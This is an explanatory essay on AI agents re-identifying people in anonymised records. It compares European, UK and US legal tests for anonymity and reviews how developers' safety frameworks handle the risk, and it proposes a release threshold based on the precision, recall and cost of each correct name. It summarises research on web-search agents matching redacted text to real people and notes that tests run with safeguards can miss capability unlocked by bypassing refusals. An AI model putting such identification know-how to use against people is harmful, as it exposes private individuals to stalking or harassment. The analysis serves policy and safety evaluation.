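Both medical findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Maier and colleagues asked whether programs can find names and whether an attacker can then undo the replacement or link the documents. Jiang and colleagues asked what the rest of the note reveals. A letter with every name replaced still contains the diagnosis, and someone who holds a patient database can use that to help identify the patient.

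The numbers do not conflict either. Maier and colleagues tried their trained attack on only 138 mentions in the discharge letters. At a success rate of 0.34%, the expected number of successes would be about 0.5, so their test was too small to detect a risk of that size. The same rate among 50,000 patients would expose about 170.

Neither team gave the notes to an agent with web search. Such an agent might connect an unusual injury to a news report, or a rare disease to a family's fundraising page, without needing the hospital's database.

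## When a result should count as dangerous

A hospital that wants to share its notes has to decide how much risk of identification is acceptable. Privacy law has tests for this, and each assumes an attacker with a certain skill and budget. AI agents give ordinary attackers more of both, so data that passed a test can later fail it.

### Reasonable effort in European law

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody has "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the people in it. A method does not count if it is illegal or impossible, or if it would take a wholly disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The European Data Protection Board took comments on its draft anonymisation guidelines until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

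In that draft, the EDPB lists possible attackers, from neighbours and rogue employees to investigative journalists and cybercriminals. A data holder cannot rely on a recipient's lack of skill if the recipient could easily hire someone skilled. It should also be wary of assuming that nobody would want to try, and should weigh what an identification would be worth against the resources it would take. A legal ban is no protection if there is good evidence that the likely attackers will ignore it.

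Suppose an institute publishes 1,250 redacted interviews, and an investigator who charges $72 an hour would need four hours for each. Investigating them all would cost $360,000, which the institute could reasonably call disproportionate. Li paid 50 cents or less per attempt, and an agent could try all the interviews at that rate for at most $625.

An attack must also be accurate enough to count as dangerous. The EDPB requires enough confidence to single someone out and treat them differently, but not certainty. Success against one person is enough. But the board does not count an attack as effective if, for example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff, gets only one right and cannot tell which.

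This makes a model's confidence ratings legally important. In the test by Wen and Li, most of the names the strongest agents gave were wrong, but the ones they gave with high confidence were usually right. An attacker who ignored the ratings would be in much the same position as the person guessing salaries, while one who used them would know which names to act on.

In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on pseudonymous data in a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After intervening at Banco Popular Español in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names.

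According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The full judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, sets two conditions for the comments the SRB shared with Deloitte to be anonymous to the firm. Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding, and unable to identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information. The court did not have to decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, because the dispute was about the SRB's own duty to tell the commenters where their data would go.

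Agents weaken the second condition because they are good at cross-checking. The court also held that if a recipient might pass the data to others who could identify people, the data is personal for that transfer. A data holder therefore has to consider the most capable person likely to receive the data next.

The European Commission proposed to relax this so that data would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify someone, according to the wording quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The EU's data protection authorities criticised the change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition from its compromise text of May 21, 2026. Negotiations had not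 yet finished.

### The motivated intruder and the expert

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks data holders to imagine a "motivated intruder". *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this person as reasonably competent, able to use the internet, libraries and public records, and willing to ask around for people who know more. The intruder could be a stalker, an estranged partner or a journalist. Holders of valuable data, such as financial records, should also consider intruders with specialist skills.

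The ICO already lists AI chatbots among the obvious sources for an intruder to use. An agent can also plan the search and judge the candidates, so a stalker with no scientific training can have one match an interview to a specialised research paper. The definition of the intruder can stay the same, but an organisation that tested its data using a few staff and a search engine tested it against a weaker intruder than it now faces.

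The US health-privacy rule, HIPAA, offers two ways to de-identify data. The first is to remove 18 listed categories of detail. This list doesn't assume a particular attacker, so it stays the same however good attackers become. The second is expert determination, which Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019) explains requires a qualified person to find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information.

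The health department has never set a number for a "very small" risk, according to Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. Two experts could therefore both follow the rule and still disagree about whether the 0.34% risk that Jiang and colleagues measured in hospital notes is very small.

| Test | Assumed attacker | What counts as success | When to review data judged safe |
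|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Anyone likely to get the data, using proportionate effort | Enough confidence to treat someone differently | Periodically, as good practice |
| UK | A competent and determined person | Reasonable certainty, not an educated guess | When new attacks or datasets appear, among other times |
| HIPAA expert | An anticipated recipient | More than a very small risk | As technology changes, or when a time limit set by the expert expires |

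A review can change what a data holder does next, but it cannot recall copies of data already released. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority answers the same yearly request for statistics three times, then refuses the fourth because the group has shrunk and press coverage has made its members easier to identify. The authority can no longer withhold the earlier figures, and the ICO warns that retracting public data is almost impossible. Reviews under the American guidance have the same limit. When a time-limited determination expires, the expert considers whether future releases need more protection, according to Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-Identification of PHI*.

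### What AI developers test

Developers have their own thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports tests under this policy on weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and cyberattacks. The *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) covers autonomy, AI research, and chemical and biological weapons under the policy, and cyberattacks in a separate chapter. Neither card's table of contents lists a test of how well the model can identify people.

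Anthropic does test for surveillance, but as a usage policy issue. For Sonnet 5, it updated a set of "tracking and surveillance" conversations, part of its tests of how the model responds to harmful requests.

For biological weapons, Anthropic also tests a version of the model without safeguards and reports the highest score any version achieves. Its other tests normally use the finished model with its safeguards, so they can show whether Sonnet 5 agrees to track someone. They don't measure how well it could do so if a user got around its refusals, so a new model could be twice as good at finding people and get the same score.

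Both cards also report scores for multi-step web search, which identification agents depend on. Anthropic presents these scores as measures of ordinary capability and gives no level at which they would count as dangerous.

The 2025 frameworks of the other two leading developers did not single out re-identification either. The April version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Later versions may differ.

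The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including those to fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, so a developer could assess re-identification as one of these risks, but the code does not specifically require it.

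### Should there be a release threshold?

A release threshold would require a developer to add safeguards, or hold a model back, once the model became good enough at identifying people. The best argument for such a threshold is that data holders cannot act in time. They judged each dataset safe to release based on the attackers of the time, and a much stronger model weakens the protection of all those datasets at once. Data holders cannot recall the copies already released, and only the developer knows in advance that such a model is coming.

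The harm could also be large in total without any single incident looking like a disaster. If attackers exposed a million people and one in a thousand then lost a job or was stalked, 1,000 people would suffer serious harm, probably in unrelated incidents.

The first objection to counting re-identification as dangerous is that developers designed their thresholds for catastrophes. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If exposure of private lives qualified, fraud and harassment would have a similar claim, and the frameworks might lose their focus. This is a good reason not to treat re-identification like a biological weapon, but it doesn't justify leaving it unmeasured, because crossing a threshold could lead developers to publish the results and monitor the model more closely without stopping its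 release.

Another objection is that the ability to identify people is also useful. New York Times journalists used an agent to search the Epstein files, and limits on identifying people could block some work like this. Data holders need the ability too, because they can't run the motivated-intruder test properly without the tools a real intruder would have.

One answer is to give approved users fuller access. Anthropic already exempts some users from the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Newsrooms and hospitals could apply for a similar exemption. But an AI company would then decide who counts as a journalist, and freelancers investigating powerful people might find it hardest to qualify.

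The most practical objection is that anyone can already download a capable model. Open-weight models were among the best in Wen and Li's main test, so holding back a similar closed model would protect few people from agents that search the web.

The objection is weaker where closed models are well ahead of open-weight ones. In Desai and colleagues' authorship tests, for example, Claude Fable 5.2's more confident answers were far more reliable than those of the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Delaying a model with such a lead could give data holders time to withdraw or rewrite sensitive material. The objection also doesn't excuse the first developer to release an open-weight model with a new level of ability, because nobody can recall the model after its release.

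### A price per correct name

Most components of a threshold could come from the legal tests. The levels below are a proposal, and a developer should set its own before seeing any results.

| Part | Proposed level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User | No specialist skill, with the model's safeguards off | Matches the motivated intruder |
| Targets | One in ten is findable from public sources | Most people are harder to find than volunteers with public profiles |
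| Precision | At least 90% | An attacker could act on the names |
| Recall | At least 10% of findable people | Excludes a few lucky hits |
| Cost | Under $30 per correct name | About a tenth of what investigators charged per person in Paleka and colleagues' study |
| Comparison | At most half the cost of the best open-weight model or older tool, or twice the recall | Shows that this release changes something |

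The cost does not include checking names by hand, because the precision requirement already limits how many are wrong. Cost alone would be a bad threshold, because an agent that guessed every time might produce correct names cheaply but also produce many wrong ones.

The web-search agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users met the proposal's requirements for precision, recall and cost. Its precision was 90%, its recall was 67%, and each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

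But everyone in that test had a LinkedIn page, and in the proposed population only one person in ten is findable. Among 1,000 accounts from that population, 100 would be findable, and the same recall would give 67 correct names. If the agent still named the wrong person for 7.4% of all accounts, as it did in the test, it would also give 74 wrong names. Precision would be about 48%, and at $1 to $4 per profile, each correct name would cost $15 to $60. The agent would clearly fail on precision and might fail on cost.

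A stricter confidence cut-off could raise the precision again, but we don't know how many correct names would remain, because the test included only people who could be found. The researchers also did not test an open-weight model or a human investigator on the same accounts, so the comparison in the last row of the table is missing. The published result therefore does not show that the agent crossed the threshold.

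Easy tests are still useful, because a model that cannot identify people who never tried to hide is unlikely to identify those who did. Anthropic has similarly used simple benchmarks to rule out dangerous levels of skill in AI research without a longer investigation. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic warns that this is becoming harder as models reach high scores on such tests. The same has happened with the Hacker News test. An agent met its precision, recall and cost requirements in February 2026, so a developer of a stronger model should skip it and test on the harder population.
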